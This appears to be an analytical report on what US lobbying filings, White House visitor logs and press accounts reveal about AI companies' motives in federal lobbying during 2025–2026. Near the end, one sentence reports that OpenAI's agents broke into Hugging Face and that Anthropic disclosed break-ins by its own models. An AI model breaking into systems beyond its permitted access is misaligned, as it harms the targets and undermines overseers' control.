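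Two companies' lobbying totals don't always measure the same thing, because companies can use different accounting methods. Each filing records the method in a box beside the amount. For the first quarter, Anthropic (2026) chose Method A, which uses the LDA's definitions and leaves out lobbying of state governments. If it did the same in the second quarter, the $1.97 million excludes anything it spent on the state campaigns that Amodei later described. Other companies may use a definition from the tax code that includes some state lobbying.

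The general issue codes don't include one for AI, so filers choose codes for related subjects. Anthropic used seven: computer industry, science and technology, defence, health, consumer issues, energy, and labour. It had used only the first three in the previous quarter.

Under each code, the company describes its specific issues in its own words. Anthropic's computer-industry page has 25 entries, and its science page repeats all of them. Some entries identify a bill, such as the Chip Security Act, while others are as broad as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight."

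Anthropic, which describes itself as an AI safety company, almost certainly lobbied on AI safety in the usual sense, even though the word "safety" appears in these descriptions only in the name of a package of bills on children's online safety. "Reliability", "standards" and "oversight" could all cover it, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards among the company's main subjects for the quarter. The company may well have avoided the word because it was trying to persuade an administration whose Commerce Department had dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute in 2025.

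Filings also name the institutions contacted. Anthropic's computer, science and defence pages list both houses of Congress, the White House Office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. The two departments are new since the first quarter. That fits other events, since Commerce acted against the company's models in June and the Treasury Secretary helped develop the proposal for an industry self-regulatory body. But the filing covers three months, so Anthropic's lobbyists might have approached Commerce in April to talk about chips, or in late June to get the models back on the market.

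Neither quarter's list includes the Department of War. Anthropic staff were presumably talking to the department, since the company was lobbying about its purchasing and publicly fighting with it over acceptable uses of Claude.

The last important field lists the lobbyists. Anthropic listed seven, and Amodei was not among them. Three were new in the first quarter, when the company had to disclose their earlier government jobs. One had been a special assistant to President Biden and his liaison to the Senate until January 2025. Another had worked at the Defense Department and for several members of the House. A company would want lobbyists with these contacts whatever its reasons for lobbying.

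The form has no field for the official whom a lobbyist contacted, the date, the number of contacts or who initiated them. One phone call to a junior White House aide would produce the same entry as 50 meetings with the chief of staff. The company also does not have to disclose its position, though some advocacy groups volunteer that they lobbied in support of a bill. Anthropic and Nvidia, for example, can both truthfully write "export controls" on the form, even though Anthropic has publicly favoured tight limits on selling advanced chips to China and Nvidia, which makes the chips, has fought such limits.

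### Who and what the law covers

The LDA defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid to make more than one lobbying contact for a client or employer, and who spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. Time spent preparing for contacts counts toward the 20 percent. A lobbying contact is an oral or written communication to a covered official about legislation, regulations, executive orders, government programmes or policies, contracts, or nominations that need Senate approval.

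Covered officials in the executive branch include the president, the vice president and everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President. The definition also includes cabinet secretaries and other senior appointees on the government's top pay schedule, generals and admirals, and political appointees in confidential or policy-making jobs. It excludes most career civil servants, even senior ones. An AI company's engineers could therefore spend months working with the career scientists who test frontier models for the government without making a lobbying contact.

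The Act also exempts many communications that would otherwise count. A written answer is exempt if a covered official asked for specific information. Comments are exempt if a company files them in a public proceeding or sends them in reply to a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Both exceptions are reasonable, because officials need to be able to ask questions and public comments are already public.

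Other exceptions cover testimony to Congress, information the law forbids anyone to disclose, and serving on a federal advisory committee. Issue One notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia sit on a White House advisory council on AI. If the federal law on advisory committees applies to that council, their work on it does not count as lobbying.

Suppose a chief executive visits the White House to warn the national security adviser about a new model's hacking abilities, and proposes a rule for testing such models. This is a lobbying contact, because the adviser is a covered official and the proposal concerns policy. But a chief executive almost certainly spends less than 20 percent of the quarter on lobbying and so doesn't count as a lobbyist, which means the company doesn't have to name them in the filing. The company has to list only the agencies its lobbyists contacted,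 so it can also leave out the White House if none of them contacted it.

In principle, the company should include the cost of the visit in its total, but a flight and a few hours' salary would hardly change a figure rounded to the nearest $10,000. If the adviser then asks for the test results in writing, the reply is exempt. If the chief executive had only described the model, without discussing policy, the visit would arguably not have been lobbying. Contacts by executives and lawyers may also explain why Anthropic's filings don't list the Department of War.

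Companies probably say most about dangerous capabilities in chief executives' briefings, technical work with government testers and written answers to officials' questions, which lobbying disclosure law covers poorly. A filing with little about safety therefore doesn't show that the company seldom raises the subject. The same gaps would also hide a meeting in which a chief executive spent ten minutes on safety and an hour asking for a contract.

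### How many people lobby on AI

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, searched House lobbying data from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 people lobbied on at least one of these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. That is about 26 percent of the 13,699 federal lobbyists that OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in politics, counted in 2025, or 25 percent of the 14,274 in LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, which compiles the same public records.

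The headline figure includes any lobbyist with one mention of AI in one quarter, even if AI was a minor part of the job. Intuit, best known for tax software, had 51 AI lobbyists by this measure, more than Google's 45 or Nvidia's 28. The 31 clients with the most AI lobbyists include Netflix, Walmart and the American Hospital Association, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of the lobbyists counted probably represented businesses that use AI or expect rules about it to affect them, and probably did not discuss the dangers of frontier models.

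Tanglis and O'Grady also warn of an undercount, because a company that writes "energy infrastructure" in a filing may mean data centres. Since many lobbyists have several clients, the two also counted lobbyist-client pairs, which rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairs. The report says this surge "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but a count of lobbyists can't establish that. Some of the lobbyists may have wanted regulation, and Congress might have failed to act anyway.

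An earlier Public Citizen report, by Luyi Cheng and Mike Tanglis in 2024, found that more than 1,100 lobbyists targeted the White House on AI in 2023, the year of Biden's executive order. The number shows that the executive branch was a major target, but it may overstate how many lobbyists contacted the White House, because each issue page of a filing lists lobbyists and institutions separately without matching them. All seven of Anthropic's lobbyists appear on pages that include the White House Office, though perhaps only two of them ever contacted anyone there.

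Although a quarter of lobbyists worked on AI at some point, AI work accounted for a much smaller share of lobbying firms' fees. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. The annual total is about 5 percent of the $2.8 billion in fees that lobbying firms reported that year, according to LegiList.

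Estimates of AI lobbying revenue depend on how the analyst treats filings that mix AI with other subjects. Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC*, a page built from the filings, divides each amount evenly among the issues listed, which is a guess, though no other split is clearly better. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported that AI lobbying revenue exceeded $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, more than the supposed record set at the end of that year. The record and the 2026 figure both come from Bloomberg Government analyses, so the method or the data probably changed between them, and they shouldn't be treated as one series.

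### What the companies spent in 2026

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million in the same quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the two companies spent a combined $3.17 million. Anthropic spent more than Nvidia's $1.25 million and OpenAI spent slightly less, at $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

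Meta remained far ahead in lobbying spending, with $7.1 million in the first quarter and $5.99 million in the second. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) put Meta's third-quarter total at $5.9 million, for about $19 million over nine months.

The third-quarter total for the three specialist companies is harder to establish. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the companies' own figures for that quarter ($1.97 million, $1.25 million and $1.2 million) add up to only $4.42 million.

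The extra $1.7 million probably comes from counting outside firms' fees twice. When a company hires a lobbying firm, the firm reports its fee as income and the company reports its total lobbying expenses. LegiList explains that the company's figure is meant to include these fees, so the site uses the larger of the two amounts for each organisation and year. Adding them together would have raised the national total for 2025 from $5.33 billion to $6.16 billion.

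Published figures for Anthropic's lobbying spending differ, possibly because some cover only its in-house filing while others include payments to outside firms. For the third quarter of 2025, Legis1, a database of congressional and lobbying records, gives $1.01 million for the in-house filing, while the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) gives $1.18 million. Aquia Group, one of Anthropic's outside firms, reported $240,000 over four filings, averaging $60,000 each. Three firms at that price would roughly account for the difference.

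POGO also reported a 61 percent rise since the third quarter of 2025, which implies a total of about $4.7 million for that quarter. Anthropic spent $1.01 million, and Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports $1.9 million for Nvidia, which would leave almost $1.8 million for OpenAI. But OpenAI's highest quarterly spending was only $1.2 million, in the second quarter of 2026. The totals therefore look too high in both quarters, as they would if POGO had added outside fees each time.

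Double counting may not explain the full $1.7 million. At $60,000 each, about 28 contracts in a single quarter would add up to that amount, which is a lot for three companies, though some firms charge more. Amended filings could account for part of it. If the overlap was proportionally the same in the third quarter, the three companies spent about $5.4 million, not $7.5 million. The growth rates are probably close to right if POGO treated every quarter the same way.

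Issue One used the companies' own totals for these three firms, but it gives $5.3 million for Alphabet in the second quarter, while Axios reports $3.57 million for Google. Issue One may have included Alphabet subsidiaries that file separately. Figures for different companies are comparable only if they come from the same kind of filing.

Whichever total is right, the sums are very small relative to the companies' revenue. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. The $3.17 million they spent on lobbying is about 0.01 percent of the $25 billion they would take in each quarter at that rate.

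Such low lobbying spending reveals almost nothing about motive. It is as odd for a company that wants to warn the government of a catastrophe as for one that wants to capture its regulator. Money probably limits neither effort, since a few well-connected lobbyists can cover Washington and the chief executive's calls cost almost nothing. These totals also leave out election spending, which is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations to industry-affiliated political groups by AI companies, their executives and investors at over $180 million before the 2026 midterms.

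The timing of the increases is also weak evidence of motive. Anthropic's lobbying grew quickly while the Pentagon was challenging its terms of use and again when Commerce restricted its models, and any company would have wanted more help in Washington at those times.

The lobbying totals combine spending by companies that want different things, and POGO notes that some of them favour more oversight. POGO also quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who said "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability," but the totals can't support that claim.

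### The issues companies list

The table shows each company's lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026 and the main subjects it disclosed or that reporters drew from its filings. The subject lists are selective, except for Anthropic's, which condenses the entries in its own report.

| Company | Spending | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy infrastructure |
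| Google | $3.57 million | Trade, China, taxes, export controls |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | Trade, China, taxes, export controls |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Standards and oversight, cybersecurity, export controls, procurement, energy, health care, jobs, children's online safety |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Trade, China, taxes, export controls |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy, defence procurement |

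The entries for Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are identical because The Next Web describes the established technology companies' "common causes" as a group. It also gives a single list of subjects for OpenAI and Anthropic, which includes copyright. Anthropic's own second-quarter filing does not mention copyright, although the company had recently faced a very expensive lawsuit over pirated books. Either its lobbyists did not raise the subject or an outside firm handled it.

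OpenAI's list is more plainly commercial than Anthropic's. It includes copyright law, which affects what OpenAI can train on, and cloud computing and infrastructure, which affect the cost of training. Anthropic lists more subjects that could involve safety, including two bills on military AI. That is slight evidence in Anthropic's favour, since a company interested only in sales would have less reason to follow such bills. But Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use, which gave it a business reason to follow them. According to Axios, all the major AI developers were closely tracking government safety standards, but any company would do that if the standards might delay its next product.

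Some entries fit a safety motive and a commercial motive equally well. Anthropic repeatedly lists distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a more capable model's answers. Limits on distillation could keep dangerous abilities from careless or hostile developers, and would also protect Anthropic from competitors who copy its work.

Lobbying on data centres is easy to miss because companies describe it in other terms. Anthropic lists "energy infrastructure" and, in the first quarter, permitting and interconnection (connecting a site to the electricity grid). Trade associations also lobby on their members' behalf and file their own reports. Tanglis and O'Grady found that the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, hired lobbyists to press the White House on data centres in 2025.

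In *Feeling the Elephant*, Hillier tried to sort AI lobbying by subject, using data downloaded from the Senate. The results were mixed, chiefly because filers bundle issues together. One filing from late 2024 shows that Microsoft paid the lobbying firm West Front Strategies $60,000. A single entry covered AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Hillier could learn a good deal about the firm's three lobbyists, one of whom had worked for Senator Mitch McConnell for eight years. But the filing didn't show which issue mattered most, which ones the lobbyists had barely mentioned, or whom they had spoken to.

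The search also missed two parts of the same filing, on antitrust and patents, that were almost certainly relevant to AI. Adding "antitrust" to the search would have brought in many filings unrelated to AI. "Safety" was a similar problem because it can mean protecting children from harmful content or preventing AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals. Most of the earlier filings that mentioned federal preemption were about banks.

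Hillier still concludes from the data that large technology companies file far more than other groups, and that venture capital firms and industry associations lobby steadily on export controls, copyright and safety. Hillier infers that big companies dominate what congressional staff hear about AI. That is plausible, but filings measure how many reports a company and its lobbying firms submit, not how often anyone listens to them.

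The information a company does include in a filing is fairly trustworthy, since somebody has to sign it and knowing violations can bring a fine of up to $200,000. The bill numbers are probably the most useful part, because they show which proposals the company cared enough about to lobby on. An observer can then look for letters or public comments in which the company took a side.

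## Records of who met whom

Lobbying filings leave out the name of the official contacted, the date and the number of contacts. White House visitor logs contain all three for in-person visitors, and the public could read them under two recent presidents.

### How the logs work

The logs exist for security. A staff member books an outsider's visit in advance, and the Secret Service uses the booking to check visitors and let them in. A spreadsheet that the Office of Management and Budget (2018) released during Trump's first term has columns for the visitor's name, the date when staff made the appointment, the date of the visit, the party's size, arrival and departure times, the official visited, the room, and the caller who requested the appointment.

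Group size is especially useful because it separates a private talk from a reception. The caller's name is less useful because staff have to book the visit whether the company requested it or the White House did. The logs are weakest on subject matter. Anne Weismann, who ran the watchdog group that counted Google's visits to the Obama White House, conceded in Fox News' *Visitor logs show Google's unrivaled White House access* that "you don't know what the meetings are about."

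The Biden White House's *Voluntary Disclosure* policy covered visits to the White House and two neighbouring office buildings, and official business at the vice president's residence. It left out staff, personal guests of the first and second families, visits whose disclosure would threaten national security, and a few "particularly sensitive meetings", such as those with possible Supreme Court nominees. The Obama White House had used much the same exceptions. Biden's staff promised to publish a monthly count of the sensitive meetings they withheld, but not of the visits they withheld for national security. A briefing on a new model's hacking abilities could plausibly fall under the national security exception.

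Contacts outside the White House are probably a bigger gap in the visitor logs. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, welcomed Biden's policy but wanted it to include virtual meetings, according to The Washington Times (2021). The logs also miss meetings held elsewhere, including at the Commerce Department, where government staff test frontier models. Fabian (2024), in *Elon Musk has only visited the White House once during Biden’s term*, reports that two senior Biden advisers discussed electric vehicles with Musk outside the White House in January 2023. In a lawsuit during Trump's first term, the Secret Service admitted that it had no system for tracking the president's visitors at Mar-a-Lago or his other properties, according to the National Security Archive's *Judge Lets Secret Service Hide White House Visitor Logs* (2018).

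### Publication since 2009

Bill Clinton and George W. Bush declined to release their White House visitor logs voluntarily. Obama agreed to release his in September 2009, after litigation, and his White House posted about six million records. Trump ended the practice in April 2017.

Three transparency groups had sued for the logs a few days before that announcement. They lost on the main point in May 2020, when a federal appeals court held that the logs are not "agency records" and so are not covered by the Freedom of Information Act (Knight Institute, *Doyle v. U.S. Dep’t of Homeland Sec*). The Act does cover some parts of the White House complex, including the budget office, and a 2018 settlement brought out some records (Security Magazine, *White House Releases Visitor Logs After Lawsuit Settlement*). *The White House Visitor Logs*, pieced together by another group, Property of the People,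 has 8,807 entries from five offices. Biden's staff posted 1,786,410 entries, according to the White House's *Visitor Logs* page.

The second Trump administration has gone back to withholding White House visitor logs. An official confirmed this in February 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House will not release visitor logs* (2025). The Presidential Records Act keeps the logs from the public until five years after a president leaves office, which would be January 2034 if Trump serves his full term.

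For a few weeks in 2026, it was unclear whether the logs would survive that long. On April 1, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion against the Act. CREW, which sued to defend the law, says no earlier president had called it unconstitutional. In May, a federal court ordered the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers to comply with the Act in full, according to American Oversight, a watchdog group in a parallel case. So historians should eventually get the logs, but nobody can use them to check what an AI company says about its meetings this year.

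### The count of executives' visits

The best-known tally for the Biden years, by the Daily Caller News Foundation (DCNF), counts 30 visits by Brad Smith and ten by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have six each. Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI developer Inflection, have three each. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not appear.

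The article is undated, but its contents place it in early 2024. It cites visits by Smith in October 2023, and the White House published that month's entries on January 30, 2024 (*October 2023 Visitor Logs Records Posted*, 2024). It also describes Suleyman as running Inflection, which he left for Microsoft in March 2024. The count therefore probably covers Biden's first 33 months. It misses nearly all of the roughly 740,000 entries that the White House posted afterwards, about two-fifths of the eventual total, so it is not a figure for his whole presidency.

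A second tally, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The List*, broadly matches the first. It also counts six meetings for Altman, and it counts seven for Nadella. The foundation accuses Microsoft of supporting censorship. Both tallies come from the same logs, so they would share any errors in them. *The List* counts 207 meetings for Microsoft and OpenAI together, 62 of them OpenAI's. Altman attended fewer than a tenth of OpenAI's meetings, which suggests that counting only chief executives' meetings captures a small part of a company's access.

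DCNF describes ten of Smith's 30 visits in enough detail to sort them. The table's last column is a judgment based on each meeting's date, official and size, since the logs don't give the subject.

| Date | Whom Smith saw | Setting | About AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to April 2023 (three visits) | Anne Neuberger, deputy national security adviser for cybersecurity | Small meetings | Probably not, though the last might have been |
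| January 2022 | President Biden | 20 people | Unlikely |
| April 2022 | Steve Ricchetti, a senior Biden adviser, and a staff member | Small meeting | Unlikely |
| December 2022 | President Biden | Large gathering | Unlikely |
| February 2023 (two visits) | Jake Sullivan, national security adviser | Private meetings | Possibly |
| April 2023 | Lael Brainard, head of the National Economic Council | Private meeting | Possibly |
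| May 2023 | Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, and a staff member | Small meeting | Probably |

The White House had little reason to discuss frontier AI with anyone before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so most of the earlier visits were probably not about it. Neuberger worked mainly on cybersecurity, and Microsoft had plenty to discuss with her after Chinese hackers broke into its email software on a huge scale in early 2021. The large gathering with Biden took place in December, the busiest month in the logs in both 2022 and 2023, presumably because of holiday parties.

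Smith's meeting with Sullivan is the hardest to classify. Microsoft had just announced a much larger investment in OpenAI, so AI was a natural subject, but a national security adviser could equally have wanted to talk about China or Ukraine. Sullivan had also advised Smith from 2017 to 2020 as a member of a Microsoft advisory council.

On a generous reading, five of the ten visits could have been about AI, but only the one with Prabhakar probably was. Smith published a five-point plan for regulating AI in the same month as that visit. DCNF also mentions several entries in September and October 2023, when Biden's staff were finishing the executive order on AI, and those visits may well have been about the order. Even so, the number of Smith's visits about AI safety is probably much closer to Amodei's six than to 30.

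Amodei and Altman run companies that sell little except AI, so AI was almost certainly the subject of most of their visits. It is unclear whether they talked about its dangers or about chips, electricity and federal contracts. The best documented of these visits was on May 4, 2023. The White House readout (2023) lists Altman, Amodei, Nadella and Pichai alongside Prabhakar, Sullivan, Brainard, the commerce secretary and the president's chief of staff, among others. The meeting's announced subject was responsible innovation in AI.

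The White House convened that meeting. Smith recalled in January 2024, according to FedScoop, that the administration had brought in four companies and given them "homework assignments" to show what they were prepared to do on safety. The voluntary commitments followed in July 2023. One entry in Amodei's count of six, and one in Altman's, therefore records an invitation that any chief executive in the industry would have accepted, whatever they thought about the dangers of AI.

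Meta had access to the White House even though Zuckerberg himself had no recorded visits. BizPac Review's *WH visitor logs indicate a very cozy relationship with Big Tech execs* (2023), citing a count by the Daily Mail, reports seven visits by Meta's senior executives between July 2021 and September 2022, compared with nine by Google's and 16 by Apple's. Apple, which had the most visits, was not developing frontier models.

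### How many visits are normal

DCNF compares Smith's 30 visits with those of Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive and later its chairman, who visited Obama's White House 18 times from 2009 to 2015. The comparison was careless, because Schmidt's figure, from Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt*, leaves out large meetings and social events, while Smith's seems to include them. But its conclusion holds even if we drop both of Smith's meetings with Biden to be safe, which leaves 28 visits in 33 months, still about four times Schmidt's rate.

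Companies with nothing to say about AI safety provide a better test. A University of Illinois study of what such access is worth to companies used 2,286 meetings between executives and federal officials from the Obama logs, according to International Business Times. David Cote, then chief executive of Honeywell, had the most meetings, with 30, and Jeff Immelt of General Electric had 22. These counts are stricter than Smith's because the study excluded follow-up visits and meetings of more than 50 people.

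Honeywell makes aircraft engines, thermostats and many other products, and sells a good deal to the government. Cote also sat on Obama's commission on the national debt, which may explain some of his visits. He made as many visits as Smith without any frightening technology to warn officials about, though over a period about two and a half times as long. So the fact that the president of a very large federal supplier visited 30 times is, by itself, very weak evidence of why he went.

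Lobbyists visit more often than their bosses. The Tech Transparency Project looked up the top policy staff of the 50 companies and groups that spent the most on lobbying, and found 128 visits by Google's Johanna Shelton. The next most frequent visitor, from the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield, made 75. Shelton visited slightly more often than the whole telecom and cable industry.

Because the logs include times, people also use the order of meetings to infer what was discussed. On November 30, 2012, two days after Google began formal talks to settle a federal antitrust investigation, a senior Obama aide saw the president's campaign manager at 1:30, a Democratic Party official an hour later and Schmidt, alone, at 3:30. The investigation ended about a month later without major charges. The Tech Transparency Project finds this suspicious, and it is reasonable to ask about it. But the group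 concedes that the string of meetings "isn't dispositive," and all three men had worked on Obama's re-election that month.

### A meeting about Mythos

Since 2025, the public has learned about White House meetings on AI mostly from journalists, who rely on people willing to talk to them. Even the guest list for a White House lunch on AI on September 29, 2026 reached the public through a press report, *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026). Such reports often describe what was pending and what people said they discussed, which the logs don't record. They are much worse for counting meetings, because uneventful ones seldom leak.

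In April 2026 Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited it to selected customers. The news agency AP says Wiles "sounded out" Amodei about the model, and an anonymous official described the meeting as part of the administration's contact with advanced AI labs. This suggests that the White House sought the meeting. AP names only Wiles as meeting him, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped bring it about. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, his worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector persuaded Wiles to help reopen contact with the company.

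Anthropic and the administration needed to reopen contact because they were in court, and any company in that position would have accepted a meeting with the president's chief of staff. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. A judge had blocked enforcement of that instruction in March, and Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon's attempt to declare it a supply-chain risk.

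Anthropic declined to comment before the meeting. When asked about it that day, Trump said he had "no idea." The White House called the meeting productive and said it had covered possible collaboration and the balance between innovation and safety.

Outsiders could at least check the warning behind the meeting. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and judged it a "step up" from models that were already improving quickly. Even Sacks, who suspected Anthropic of scaring people as a tactic, thought the danger this time was "more on the real side." Their agreement shows that Anthropic had something true and important to tell officials. It is weaker evidence of the company's motive, because a purely commercial developer with the same model would also have wanted to be the first to tell the government.

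### The order that Trump postponed in May

The most important contacts in 2026 were reportedly phone calls. On May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already in the air.

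Most of the draft order dealt with the government's own computer systems. Under the disputed part, agencies would design a voluntary process in which developers could give the government and "trusted partners" access to a powerful model up to 90 days before release, to find and fix weaknesses. The National Security Agency would lead classified work on which models qualified. The draft stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, and Frazier and Rozenshtein thought it about as modest as a federal intervention in frontier AI could be.

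Journalists who spoke to people involved agree that there were last-minute conversations about Trump's AI executive order but differ on which ones mattered. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks each spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Its source said the main reason for the delay was Trump's own dislike of regulation, and that Sacks "hated" the order too. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* attributes more influence to the industry, reporting that the three men persuaded the White House to call off the order by appealing to officials who wanted faster AI development, including some on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

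Politico's account, relayed in Daily Tribune's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026), focuses on Sacks. Officials had believed he supported the order, but the night before the signing he began to worry that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory. He surprised White House staff by calling Trump on Thursday morning. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk and Meta both denied swaying the decision. Trump said only that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

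The conversations almost certainly took place, because several newsrooms reported them independently and the denials concern only their effect. It is much less certain that they changed Trump's mind. He already disliked regulation and may have needed little persuading, and officials who lost the argument have a motive to blame a billionaire's phone call. It's also unclear who placed the calls with Zuckerberg and Musk. Sacks, who had left his White House post earlier that year but still advised Trump, evidently placed his own.

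If the reports are right, the episode reveals more about motive than a year of visitor logs could, because companies took different sides on the same text. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor's source. If Meta and Musk's xAI were acting out of concern about safety, we wouldn't expect them to oppose a voluntary review, so the reports count somewhat against that explanation for them. The evidence isn't very strong, because even Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted the order signed, allow that someone could sincerely think the security gain small compared with the harm of slowing American developers. OpenAI's support isn't strong evidence of concern either, since the order required nothing of it and might have made a stricter law look unnecessary.

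None of this would appear in a visitor log, even a published one. Trump signed a revised order on June 2, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). It cut the maximum early-access period from 90 days to 30. The objectors would have wanted a change like this, but no public record connects it to any of them.

### Meetings about the testing rules

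Altman was due at the White House the day after Trump signed the order. The order gave officials 60 days to decide which models to review and how, so almost every important detail was still open. It is unclear who asked for the visit or whom Altman was to see. OpenAI's staff said he now came to Washington at least once a quarter and would present the company's ideas on how AI developers and the government should work together.

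OpenAI itself gave that description at a press briefing that morning. Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* reports that the company wanted a larger role for the Commerce Department's testing centre, more openness about the results of government evaluations, and more oversight of models that improve themselves. The company was also preparing to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. On the same trip, Altman was due to meet Senator Bernie Sanders, who had just proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of big AI companies, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who disliked the idea. Altman therefore had several good reasons to be in Washington, and safety could easily have been one of them.

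That summer, Amazon took concerns about safety at Anthropic to Bessent, according to Axios, although he did not oversee AI testing. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also competes with it by developing its own models, which makes Amazon's motive especially hard to determine.

On August 4, just after the 60 days ended, the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to review the finished framework. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models, so safety was bound to come up. The companies agreed to the arrangement, and the administration decided not to publish it.

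The public knows about the framework from leaks, so even basic facts about it are hard to establish. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, it reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or the risk. Nolan writes that developers may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, while SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) gives the period as "at least 30 days". The June order's limit makes Nolan's version more likely.

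Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Open-weight models appear to fall outside it. Some observers think this helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Others think it hurts them, because customers may prefer a government-approved model. If nobody can tell which companies the framework favours, attending the meeting can't show that a company was seeking an advantage. Attending can't show concern about safety either, because a developer that stayed away would have let its rivals hear the rules without it.

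Zuckerberg's case shows how much access depends on who is president. He had no entries in the Biden logs, but Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that he pitched an AI accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted the text that companies signed in September 2026.

### Registers that name the subject

Some governments publish more useful records. UK departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, with the stated purpose of each meeting. The European Commission has published the meetings of commissioners, their closest advisers and its most senior officials since late 2014, and it extended this requirement to lower-ranking managers in 2025. In Canada, lobbyists file monthly reports of their arranged conversations with senior officials. The US has one comparable register, kept by the White House office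 that reviews agencies' draft regulations. Anyone may ask that office for a meeting about a draft, and it publishes the date, the attendees and any documents they handed over.

| Record | Date | Official | Subject | Who asked for the meeting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lobbying filings | Quarter only | Institution only | Broad list for the quarter | Not stated |
| White House visitor logs | Yes | Yes | Not reliably | Not stated |
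| White House regulatory-review log | Yes | Yes | The draft rule | The outside party |
| UK ministerial returns | Yes | Yes | A short phrase | Not stated |
| European Commission lists | Yes | Yes | A short description | Not stated |
| Canadian monthly reports | Yes | Yes | Broad categories | Usually the lobbyist |

Canada's reports are unusual because they give evidence of who started a conversation. A lobbyist generally doesn't have to report a conversation about policy if the official started it, so an entry about an AI bill normally means that the company approached the government. This rules out one of the four explanations for a meeting, that the government asked for it. The same exemption means that meetings like the White House's "homework" session could go unreported.

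The American regulatory-review log would be the best of these records for judging motive, since a company's documents can show what it wanted. But the log covers only draft regulations, and the decisions that mattered most to frontier developers in 2026 were an executive order, a voluntary framework and a Commerce Department letter to one company.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, used the European lists to study meetings on AI in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Industry accounted for well over four-fifths of the meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI that year, and the rest were with civil society groups and academics. Researchers can't make the same count from the White House logs, because they can't tell which meetings were about AI.

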